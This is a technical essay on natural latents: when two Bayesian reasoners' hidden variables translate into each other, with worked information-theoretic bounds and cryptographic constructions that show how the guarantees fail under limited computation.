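Even with unlimited computation, two observers can explain the same data differently, because models with different hidden variables can make identical predictions. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem well known. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one observer can be sure that its hidden variables translate into another's.

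The theorems assume two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probability model of the same world. Both models cover two observed parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and agree on the probability of every pair of observations. Each model also has a latent, an unobserved variable that accounts for all of the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$ may otherwise be completely different.

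### Mediation and redundancy

A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$. It satisfies redundancy if an observer can work it out from either part alone, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A natural latent satisfies both. The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow each an error in bits:

$$I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}}, \qquad H(\Lambda|X_1) \le \varepsilon_{\text{red}}, \quad H(\Lambda|X_2) \le \varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

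The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because any region with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of it. It also mediates between regions some distance apart. The molecules' motion is chaotic, so once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one region gives almost no information about the other.

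Similarly, the rolls of a die are independent given its bias, but a single roll reveals very little about that bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500, each giving about the same estimate of the bias. Grouping observations this way also improves their error bounds, which get worse as the number of observables grows.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

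Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'$ is a possibly different variable that satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. They prove it with diagrams, but it also follows from the data processing inequality. Given $\Lambda$, separate calculations on $X_1$ and $X_2$ can't create information between the two results, so

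$$I(f_1(X_1); f_2(X_2)\,|\,\Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda) = 0.$$

Both results equal $\Lambda'$, and a variable's mutual information with itself is its entropy, so the left side is $H(\Lambda'|\Lambda)$, which must be zero.

With errors, the chain rule gives

$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) = I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'|\Lambda,X_1).$$

The last term is at most $H(\Lambda'|X_1)$. The term before it is at most $I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'|X_2)$, because $\Lambda'$ can tell us no more about $X_1$ than $X_2$ does, apart from whatever part of $\Lambda'$ we can't work out from $X_2$. Altogether,

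$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. Any two natural latents therefore determine each other, so they differ only in how they label their values.

Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents for this reason. A system that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel would benefit from sending the smallest mediator. This argument is an intuition rather than a theorem, and it concerns a limit on how much a system can transmit, not on how much it can compute.

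### The median of a thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell test the theorem on a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

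The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy terms is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Calculated directly, the uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The median is not itself a natural latent, because it mediates badly between the two batches. The batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and about 2.9 bits remain once Carol knows the first median.

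### What Alice can guarantee

Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, but she doesn't know which latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if her latent mediates, she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, every mediator determines it, including Bob's. The converse starts from the assumption that her latent is a function of every mediator Bob might use. A copy of $X_1$ is one such mediator, because once Bob knows $X_1$, learning it again adds no information about $X_2$. A copy of $X_2$ is another, for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ and also of $X_2$, which is redundancy. The theorem has to assume that her latent mediates, because a constant is a function of every mediator but explains nothing about how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related.

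"Is a function of" here means only that $H(\Lambda^A|\Lambda^B)$ is zero, or small in the approximate case. An earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, uses the same definition and leaves open whether a single function then gives the right answer with high probability. One does, because by a standard inequality the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits. If that entropy is 0.12 bits, Alice could translate Bob's latent correctly at least 94 per cent of the time.

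The theorem doesn't limit how long that translation takes. Bob's latent could also be an encrypted copy of $X_1$, and Alice might then have to break the cipher. Wentworth and Lorell claim translatability "in principle" and add that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### How noise affects natural latents

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$ and if the two parts are independent given that shared value. For example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ might each consist of one shared bit and one private random bit. The shared bit is then the natural latent.

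*two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates the two conditions for a natural latent to older quantities in information theory. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that two people can each compute with certainty from their own observation. Wyner common information is the number of bits that the simplest exact mediator carries about the two observations. The mutual information is at least the Gács–Körner quantity and at most the Wyner quantity. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal, and a little noise breaks this equality.

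The table shows the three quantities, in bits, when $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a copy with occasional errors.

| Share of wrong copies | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 per cent | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 10 per cent | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

In the second row, no informative variable is exactly redundant, but $X_1$ is still a good approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, and someone who sees only $X_2$ has 0.045 bits of uncertainty about $X_1$. In the third row, this uncertainty is 0.469 bits, nearly as large as the mutual information the latent is supposed to explain.

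### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

The bias of a coin or die doesn't strictly meet the redundancy condition. If the bias can be any real number, no finite batch of flips determines all its decimal places, and $H(\Lambda|X_1)$ is infinite. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker condition, under which either part has to tell an observer nearly everything about the latent that both parts together would:

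$$I(\Lambda;X_2|X_1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad I(\Lambda;X_1|X_2) \le \varepsilon.$$

A stochastic natural latent is one that meets both this condition and mediation. It may contain any amount of irrelevant detail or noise. A deterministic natural latent meets the stricter condition in the 2025 paper.

A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives an example. Suppose your mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples below roughly the same temperature. Once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, so temperature is a stochastic natural latent. You still don't know the exact temperature, only whether it is cold enough for fog and goose pimples, which is the deterministic natural latent.

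Even the weaker condition has a price. *approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that for any latent and any two observables,

$$I(\Lambda;X_2|X_1) + I(\Lambda;X_1|X_2) = I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda).$$

For Carol's coin, the two batches together carry about 4.9 bits about the bias and share 3.9 bits, and the mediation error is zero. The redundancy errors therefore total 1 bit, half a bit per batch. Using larger batches doesn't reduce these errors, because a second batch of the same size always halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. For a six-sided die, which has five unknown probabilities, the same reasoning gives about 2.5 bits per batch.

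Allowing some mediation error can reduce the redundancy errors. The post derives the best possible tradeoff for two normally distributed observables. If they are almost perfectly correlated but not identical, the largest of the three errors is at least about 0.21 bits. That is small if the observables share ten bits of information, but large if they share only half a bit.

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem covers deterministic natural latents. How widely it applies therefore depends on whether a nearly as good deterministic natural latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and that August they announced their own, in which the deterministic latent's errors were at most about nine times the stochastic one's. They withdrew it after Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step.

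A new proof arrived in August 2026. Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, spent about a month getting language models to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For observables with finitely many values, and any latent $\Lambda$, it proves that some function $g$ of the observables satisfies

$$I(X_1;X_2|g) + H(g|X_1) + H(g|X_2) \le C\,\big[I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda) + I(\Lambda;X_1|X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2|X_1)\big]$$

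with $C = 1771$. A commenter who had separately written a formal statement of the conjecture confirmed that the proof settles that version too. Further Lean proofs lowered $C$ to 698 and then to 96, showed that it can't be below about 1.948, and extended the result to more than two observables with a bound that depends on their number.

The theorem settles the conjecture, but with $C = 96$ its bound is of little use unless the stochastic errors are very small. For Carol's coin they add up to 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. A constant latent, which carries no information, has a total error of only 3.9 bits. If $C$ were 2, which is close to the value Lorell's numerical experiments had suggested, the guaranteed total would be at most 2 bits.

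The result concerns the sum of the errors, and a stronger version is false. Suppose $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$ with 10 per cent of the bits wrong, and a stochastic latent reveals $X_1$ at random, one time in a hundred. This latent's mediation error is slightly lower than a constant latent's, and its redundancy errors total about 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much.

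Lorell would still like a constructive proof. The existing proof shows that $g$ exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. A reasoner with unlimited computation could find $g$ by trying every function of the observables.

### What the two reasoners must already share

Alice and Bob are exact Bayesian reasoners, with a definite probability for every combination of observations and latent values. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are strings of a million bits each, there are $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible observations alone. The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same $X_1$ and $X_2$. All the conditions use Shannon's measures, which assume unlimited computation.

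The theorem's assumption that both reasoners make the same predictions is also demanding. A reader who has the key to a cipher and one who can't find it will predict the next block of keystream differently, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for small differences between the two reasoners' predictions.

Wentworth's post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024) had already shown that such an allowance can't simply be added. Its example is a cable that takes in a million random bits, $X_1$, and puts out a million bits, $X_2$. The output equals the input if the cable works, and is random and unrelated to the input if the cable is broken. Alice assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$ to the cable being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

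For Alice, $X_1$ is a natural latent with an error of about $2^{-50}$ times a million bits, or $2^{-30}$ bits. For Bob, an empty latent is natural with about the same error, since he thinks the input and output are almost certainly unrelated. The divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million bits. With longer strings and smaller probabilities, the errors of both latents can be made arbitrarily small while the gap between the latents grows exponentially relative to the divergence.

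Several readers doubted that this is a fault. Alice and Bob hold opposite theories of the cable, and a short message can reasonably overturn a theory of a large system. Whether agents with realistic training would ever differ in this way is a separate question. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole and notes that the two agents could in principle settle their disagreement by experiment. Here one transmission would be enough, because if the output matches the input, Bob's odds that the cable works rise from $2^{-50}$ to about $2^{999{,}950}$.

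*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also describes a partial repair. Alice and Bob each build a latent by resampling, drawing a new value for each observable from its distribution given the others. Their latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but Alice and Bob now agree to within about 100 bits on what any value of the latent implies about $X_1$ and $X_2$. An addition from July 2024 proves a general bound of this kind, though the bound loosens in proportion to the number of observables.

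## Do natural latents pick out what a bounded learner can find?

The conditions for a natural latent do not limit the time needed to compute one. With standard cryptography, one can therefore build latents that satisfy mediation and redundancy exactly, but that no feasible learner could find or one learner could not translate into another's terms. One can also build systems whose exact natural latent is far larger than anything a bounded learner would use. The checks below are deductions from Wentworth and Lorell's definitions. Apart from one observation about one-way permutations, nobody seems to have published these examples in terms of natural latents.

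### A seed hidden in random-looking data

Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a random 128-bit seed to 1,024 bits, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two halves of the output. Suppose also that no two seeds give the same first half or the same second half. The generator's security doesn't guarantee this, but the assumption is mild, because if the halves were truly random, the chance that any two of the $2^{128}$ seeds shared a first or second half would be about $2^{-256}$.

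The seed then meets both conditions without error, so it is an exact natural latent. It determines both halves, so $I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda) = 0$, and each half determines it, so $H(\Lambda|X_1) = H(\Lambda|X_2) = 0$. It has 128 bits of entropy, and any other exact natural latent is a relabelling of it.

If the generator is secure, an efficient observer can't distinguish the output from 1,024 coin flips. The two halves of a sequence of coin flips are independent, so their natural latent is a constant, which carries no information.

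A trained model would come to the same conclusion. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, considers any efficiently computable model $\mu$ that fits a generator's $n$-bit output at least as well as the uniform distribution $U$ does. The model must also give every string at least an exponentially small probability, as the output layer of a typical neural network does. Let

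$$f(x) = \log_2\frac{2^{-n}}{\mu(x)}$$

be the number of extra bits that $\mu$ needs to encode $x$, compared with treating $x$ as coin flips. Averaged over the generator's outputs, $f$ is at most zero, because $\mu$ fits them at least as well as $U$ does. Averaged over real coin flips, $f$ equals the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(U\|\mu)$, which is never negative. If the two averages differed noticeably, $f$ would give an efficient test that breaks the generator. The divergence is therefore negligible, and the model is almost exactly uniform. In such a model the two halves are almost independent, so any latent that is nearly redundant has almost no entropy.

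The error tolerance in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't help here. Under the true distribution, the constant latent has a mediation error of

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(X_1,X_2)\,\|\,P(X_1)P(X_2)\big) = I(X_1;X_2) = 128 \text{ bits}.$$

The theorem then bounds the uncertainty about the seed, given the constant latent, by $128 + 2 \times 0$ bits. The actual uncertainty is also 128 bits, so the bound holds with equality but guarantees nothing. It would be useful only if the error were much smaller. Yet no efficient test can distinguish the true pair from an independent one with more than negligible advantage, so a bounded observer would take the error to be zero.

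The theorem also requires the two reasoners to make the same predictions, and they don't. The unlimited reasoner can predict $X_2$ from $X_1$ with certainty, while the bounded observer gives each of the $2^{512}$ possibilities about the same probability. As with the cable, an experiment could settle the disagreement, but only if the unlimited reasoner takes part. It can announce $X_2$ before anyone reveals it, or announce the seed, which the bounded observer can check with one run of the generator. Two bounded observers experimenting without this help would find nothing.

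The example refutes the idea that any good reasoner can always find an exact natural latent. It is compatible with the theorem. It is also compatible with the expectation that bounded learners will agree with one another, since they would all settle on the constant.

One repair is to require fast programs that compute the latent from each part. This rules out the seed, because a fast program that recovered the seed from one half would break the generator. But this requirement isn't enough when a fixed key hides the latent.

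### Two encryptions of one message

In a public-key encryption scheme, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Secure schemes add fresh random bits each time, so encrypting the same message twice gives two different ciphertexts. Fix a pair of keys, draw a random message $M$, and let

$$X_1 = \mathrm{Enc}(M, r_1), \qquad X_2 = \mathrm{Enc}(M, r_2),$$

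where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are independent random bits.

Given $M$, the two ciphertexts depend only on $r_1$ and $r_2$, so they are independent and $M$ mediates exactly. If decryption never fails, each ciphertext determines $M$, so $M$ is also exactly redundant. The message is therefore an exact natural latent. Unlike the seed, it can be computed by a short, fast program consisting of the decryption algorithm and the secret key.

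If the scheme is secure, no efficient learner can find that program. Such a learner can't tell encryptions of one message from encryptions of another, so it can't distinguish a pair with a shared message from a pair with two unrelated messages. It can't detect that the two parts have something in common. More data wouldn't help, because anyone with the public key can already produce as many pairs as they like, together with the messages inside them. If a learner could use these examples to work out how to decrypt, the scheme would be insecure.

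A version with a secret key requires only one-way functions, a weaker assumption than public-key encryption. Fortnow describes a permutation $f_k$, such as the cipher AES, that is easy to compute and invert with the key $k$. As with the fixed-key file, a short, fast model of the pairs $(f_k(x), x)$ exists, but a learner that found it from examples would have broken the cipher. If $X_1 = f_k(x)$ and $X_2 = x$, then $x$ is another exact natural latent that no feasible learner would detect. The public-key version is more striking because the learner may know everything about how the data were made except the secret key.

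So a definition of natural latents for bounded learners has to consider whether a learner could find fast programs for the latent, not just whether such programs exist.

Someone might create a similar situation on purpose when studying an ordinary object. Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptographic Sensing*, ask whether one can measure a physical object so that an outside observer can't make sense of the signals. They also ask whether someone could learn a natural concept from contrived labelled examples that are useless to anyone who doesn't know the reasoning behind their selection. They define problems of this kind and give both positive and negative results.

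### Complexity barriers between sciences

In *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue that nature may contain hidden variables of this kind. They imagine an animal that always moves its right limb when it sees red and its left limb when it sees green. Its brain has 60 neurons, each either active or inactive, and almost every trial produces a new pattern of activity. The pattern determines the movement, but researchers can't find anything the "red" patterns have in common.

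The colour is an exact natural latent between the neural pattern and the movement. Each determines the colour. The colour also determines the movement, so once the colour is known, the pattern adds no information about the movement. The researchers can easily read this latent from the movement, but they can't read it from the neurons.

Herzog and colleagues call such an obstacle a complexity barrier, and suggest that it could prevent scientists from explaining a high-level regularity in lower-level terms even if everything is physical. Their real-world example is Huntington's disease. The number of repeats of a short DNA sequence predicts how early a patient will die, but they say researchers can't yet make this prediction from the state of the brain, even though the disease damages the brain.

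Part of their argument is that observing all $2^{60}$ patterns, at one per second, would take longer than the age of the universe. This is weak, because a learner rarely needs to see every case. If the colour were the parity of an unknown subset of the neurons, there would be just as many patterns and single neurons would usually reveal nothing, yet Gaussian elimination would find the rule from about 120 recordings. Their smaller example, with two neurons, also fails as printed. It codes red as 11 or 10 and green as 01 or 00, so the first neuron alone determines the colour. Using the exclusive-or of the two neurons as the colour would have avoided this.

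Herzog and colleagues' appendix relies partly on a theorem about formulas that join three groups of conditions with "or". The theorem shows only that it is hard to find a formula of the same form, and a learner that may express the rule in another form can learn it efficiently. Herzog and colleagues also cite a result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, which is better support because it applies whatever form the learner's answer takes, provided that certain problems in number theory are hard.

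These results show that complexity barriers are possible, but not that the brain or any other natural system has one. Herzog and colleagues agree that this is an empirical question, and add that scientists could disprove a barrier by finding the reduction but could never prove that one exists. They describe temperature as an easy case because it corresponds to the average energy per atom. Temperature is also the standard example of a natural latent, and almost any learner can compute an average.

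### Latents that translate in one direction

Two learners may also have natural latents that determine each other but that only one of them can translate. Let $f$ be a one-way permutation, let $k$ be a random string, and let

$$y = f(k), \qquad X_1 = (y, r_1), \qquad X_2 = (y, r_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are independent noise. Alice's model uses $k$ as its latent, and Bob's uses $y$.

Given $y$, only the independent noise remains, so $y$ mediates. Because $k$ determines $y$ and the noise doesn't depend on $k$, $k$ mediates too. Both parts contain $y$, and $y$ determines $k$ because $f$ is a permutation, so both latents are redundant. Both are therefore exact natural latents, with $H(k|y) = H(y|k) = 0$. Alice can translate her latent into Bob's by computing $f(k)$, but Bob would have to invert $f$ to translate his into hers, which is infeasible.

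The failure can affect a single word. Suppose both parts also record a random selection of positions in $k$, and Alice calls a case "blue" if $k$ has an odd number of 1s in those positions. Bob's latent determines whether each case is blue, but by the Goldreich–Levin theorem, Bob can't guess this noticeably better than chance.

Before Wentworth and Lorell published their theorem, Erik, Leon and Lawrence pointed out in *Natural Abstractions* that a variable and its image under a one-way permutation have the greatest possible mutual information, even though the image is of no practical help in finding the original. People who claim that different minds learn the same abstractions usually mean that translating between those minds' abstractions would be fairly easy. Erik, Leon and Lawrence doubt that information theory alone can state this claim, and they leave open whether most of the existing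 results would carry over to a theory with computational limits. A later review of their post recommends studying the learning process itself, including how much data and computation each abstraction takes to learn.

Alice can't infer $k$ from the observations alone, so she must have produced the data herself or hold a trapdoor, a secret that makes $f$ easy to invert. Trapdoors require a stronger assumption than one-way permutations do. If the data instead contained $k$ itself and a learner kept only $f(k)$, that learner could compute its latent from the data but couldn't use it to predict the data. Neither case involves two learners who can each compute their latent from the data and use it to predict the data, so the example doesn't show that translation between such learners would fail.

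Physics may contain a translation problem of this kind. Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* discusses a conjectured equivalence between a theory of a universe with gravity and a theory of its boundary without gravity. A one-to-one dictionary is supposed to connect their states. The dictionary seems to be efficient to apply to anything outside a black hole, but exponentially hard to apply to the inside, because the corresponding part of the boundary state looks random. Nobody has proved this, and physicists don't know of a boundary description for a universe like ours. The states are also quantum, so the definition of a natural latent doesn't apply to them directly.

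### Homomorphically encrypted minds

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting them. Aaronson reports a thought experiment by Daniel Gottesman, in which Alice wants to read encrypted emails but has only the public key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the simulation with that key, and runs it on the emails. The simulated Alice would then read the emails unencrypted, if one accepts that a simulation can read. Encrypting the simulation is easy, but getting the answer out again would take exponential time, an asymmetry like the one between $k$ and $y$.

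Andrew Drucker, a former student of Aaronson's, proposed a variant in which an encrypted simulation of a human brain runs in our galaxy while the only decryption key is in another. Nobody in our galaxy could efficiently distinguish the computer's states from random bits. Does the simulation produce a conscious mind in our galaxy?

jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that it probably does, if digital computers can be conscious at all. With the key nearby, encryption is just another layer of software. Moving the key a centimetre away shouldn't make any difference, and neither should the next centimetre. Destroying the key a light-year away shouldn't affect the mind either, since nothing near the computer changes. There could then be a mind whose beliefs nobody could efficiently work out, even from complete knowledge of the physical state.

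jessicata sees three ways to respond. One can accept that no efficient procedure leads from reality to all the minds in it, or suppose that reality has more computing power than physics does, or suppose that it contains more information than physics describes.

One commenter objects that a rainbow's appearance may also be infeasible to compute from the exact state of the atmosphere, yet nobody thinks rainbows go beyond physics. On this view, the physical state can determine something without making it easy to compute. jessicata replies that a rainbow isn't obviously hard to compute in the way a ciphertext is hard to decrypt. Another commenter suggests that the main difficulty in understanding any brain, encrypted or not, is finding the right abstractions. The reply is that an observer of an ordinary brain can at least see its inputs and outputs and notice when it returns to a similar state,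 whereas encryption hides all of this.

Vanessa Kosoy takes the opposite view in the comments on Aaronson's post. In Kosoy's theory, a universe runs a program only if different outputs from the program would change the universe's physical history, and this depends on what the agent knows. Unless Alice has the key or enough computing power to find it, she can't predict how her behaviour would affect the encrypted states, so she shouldn't expect to experience anything inside the encryption.

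The definition of a natural latent, like the rainbow objection, treats determination as enough. Suppose the encrypted mind remembers some fact throughout a run, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the computer's states at two times. With the key pair fixed, each state determines the fact, so the fact is redundant. But the fact probably doesn't mediate between the two states. Computing on encrypted data is usually deterministic, so the earlier state determines the later one, and the two share far more than one memory.

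### A system that never loses information

The same thing happens in any deterministic system, and the effect is greatest when the system is also reversible, meaning each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor. Let $X_1$ be the state now and $X_2$ the state some time later. Each determines the other, so the whole state is both redundant and a mediator, which makes it an exact natural latent. Every other exact natural latent is a relabelling of it.

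Suppose the state consists of an 8-bit quantity $E$, which never changes, and a 128-bit remainder $Z$. Both start random. At each step, a cipher with a fixed secret key scrambles $Z$. To an efficient observer without the key, the new value of $Z$ looks like a fresh random string. The table gives the errors of two latents, in bits, first under the true distribution and then under the observer's best model. The redundancy error is the larger of the two.

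| Latent | True mediation error | True redundancy error | Apparent mediation error | Apparent redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 128 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 |

The observer would keep $E$, the only thing about the present state that it can use to predict the later one. But $E$ isn't a natural latent by the exact definition, because it leaves 128 bits of dependence unexplained. The whole state is a natural latent, but to the observer it consists mostly of details that disappear after one step.

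Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example, a random process whose state splits into a part that is almost certainly conserved over some period and a part that the process thoroughly mixes. They expect the conserved part, which is the smaller latent, to be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. The mixing in their example destroys information, whereas in the cipher system it only hides information from observers who lack the key and can't find it.

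The key is essential here, because an observer that knew the system's exact state and law could run the law forward and compare the result with $X_2$. A polynomial-time observer can always do this when the law is known and the number of steps is polynomial, so only a stricter time limit could prevent it. Guan and Montgomery, in *On Sequential Functions and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, study functions that even a massively parallel computer can't evaluate much faster than an ordinary user can. They prove a separation between these functions and one-way functions, so the case of a stricter time limit needs its own assumption. For unknown laws, Yang and Engelhardt (2023), in *The Complexity of Learning (Pseudo)random Dynamics of Black Holes*, prove that quantum algorithms with bounded computation can't accurately predict random or pseudorandom reversible dynamics.

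Limited measurement can have the same effect as limited computation. Erik and colleagues' summary of Wentworth's views explains that most information fails to spread because untracked variables disturb it at each step, and chaos speeds up the loss. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ record positions to ten decimal places, and small errors grow by a factor of ten trillion between the two measurements. Then even an unlimited reasoner can learn almost nothing about $X_2$ from $X_1$ beyond what the system conserves. The reversible example shows that the definition doesn't lead to large-scale concepts when the observables describe the whole system exactly, but it doesn't count against natural latents between coarse measurements.

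This affects even the example of temperature. If a reasoner's uncertainty about a gas is just the standard equilibrium distribution, distant regions are independent given the temperature, whatever the reasoner can compute. But suppose it knows that all $N$ molecules started in the left half of a sealed container and then spread out. At equilibrium, doubling the volume adds one bit of uncertainty per molecule, but reversible dynamics keep the true entropy constant. If each half of the container now looks like equilibrium on its own, the missing $N$ bits must lie in the dependence between the halves. For a litre of air, the temperature's mediation error would be more than $10^{22}$ bits. To use those bits, a reasoner would have to know every position and velocity almost exactly and be able to run the collisions backwards.

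## When do the guarantees survive limited computation?

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee survives limited computation if we also require that Alice can quickly compute her latent from each part of the data, and that Bob can quickly generate realistic examples of one part from his latent. Bob can then translate his latent into Alice's by generating an example and applying Alice's function to it. Wentworth and Lorell don't state this result, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines.

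### Translation by sampling

Suppose Alice's latent is $\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are fast programs. Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and he has a fast program that takes a value of $\Lambda^B$ and draws a fresh sample $X_1'$ from the distribution of $X_1$ given that value.

Once $\Lambda^B$ is known, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$. Replacing $X_1$ with the fresh sample therefore leaves the distribution of the pair unchanged. Since $f_1$ and $f_2$ always agree on real pairs, they also agree on the new pair:

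$$f_1(X_1') = f_2(X_2) = \Lambda^A.$$

If $f_1$ and $f_2$ disagree on a fraction $\delta$ of real pairs, Bob's answer differs from $f_2(X_2)$ with probability $\delta$. This holds even if Alice's latent doesn't mediate.

In the example of Carol's coin, Alice's latent could be the majority result in a batch of 1,000 flips, and Bob's could be the coin's bias. Bob simulates 1,000 flips with that bias and reports the majority. His answer differs from Alice's about 1.8 per cent of the time, because two batches from the same coin sometimes have different majorities. The best possible guess from the bias is wrong about 1.3 per cent of the time, and Bob can get close to that by simulating many batches and reporting the most common majority.

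Bob's latent doesn't have to mediate exactly either. Suppose only that no fast test can tell $(X_1', X_2)$ from $(X_1, X_2)$ with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. Checking whether $f_1$ of the first part equals $f_2$ of the second is itself a fast test, and real pairs pass it with probability $1-\delta$. So

$$\Pr[f_1(X_1') = f_2(X_2)] \ge 1 - \delta - \varepsilon.$$

This helps with the litre of air that started in one half of its container, where temperature leaves an enormous dependence unexplained. If no feasible test can detect that dependence, it adds almost nothing to $\varepsilon$. Alice's and Bob's predictions also no longer need to be identical, as long as Bob's samples pass the tests.

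The table shows where the cryptographic constructions fail.

| Construction | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A seed hidden in a generator's output | No fast program computes the seed from either half |
| Two encryptions of one message | Computing the message takes the secret key, and anyone with the key can tell real pairs from the unrelated ones that Bob would generate |
| A random string and its one-way image | No fast program computes the string from the data, though the image meets the conditions and is translatable |
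| A reversible system scrambled by a cipher | Computing the whole earlier state from the later one takes the key, though the conserved quantity is easy to read from both |

Even if a fast translation exists, Bob may not be able to learn it. Suppose Alice holds the secret key to the two encryptions and Bob's latent is a copy of $X_1$. The copy mediates, and Bob can sample $X_1 by repeating the copy. Decryption then translates his latent into Alice's, but he can't learn to decrypt from examples. The result therefore applies if Bob can show Alice an example and ask what she calls it, but not if he has to work out her concept alone.

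### The regularity lemma

Bob needs a latent that passes the fast tests, so it matters whether such latents exist. A general theorem about imitating complicated functions gives a partial answer. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, consider any function $g$ with values between −1 and 1, however hard it is to compute, and any class $F$ of tests with values in the same range. They prove that some function $h$, built from at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$ of the tests, satisfies

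$$\left|E[f(X)g(X)] - E[f(X)h(X)]\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in } F.$$

The proof builds $h$ step by step, starting from $h = 0$. If some test $f$, or its negative, has a correlation above $\varepsilon$ with the remaining error $g - h$, add $\varepsilon f$ to $h$. The average squared error then falls by

$$2\varepsilon E[f(g-h)] - \varepsilon^2 E[f^2] \ge 2\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2.$$

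The squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative, so the process stops within $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, or 100 steps for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With a slightly longer argument, $h$ can also be kept between −1 and 1.

The lemma splits $g$ into a part $h$ that takes little computation and a remainder that no test in $F$ can distinguish from noise. If $g$ is one output bit of a pseudorandom function, written as +1 or −1, then $h = 0$ is enough and the remainder is all of $g$. When $g$ takes only the values +1 and −1, $h$ is also close to the best available predictor, in that every function in $F$ has an average error of at least half that of $h$, minus $\varepsilon/2$.

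### Imitating a short latent

Cryptographers extended the lemma from a single bit to short strings to find out how much harm a leak can do. Suppose an attacker sees data $X$ and $\ell$ bits of leaked information $A$. If the attacker could have produced a convincing imitation of $A$ from $X$, the leak gives little help. Jetchev and Pietrzak showed in *How to Fake Auxiliary Input* (2013) that such an imitation $h(X)$ always exists, meaning that no test in a chosen class can tell $(X, A)$ from $(X, h(X))$ with an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

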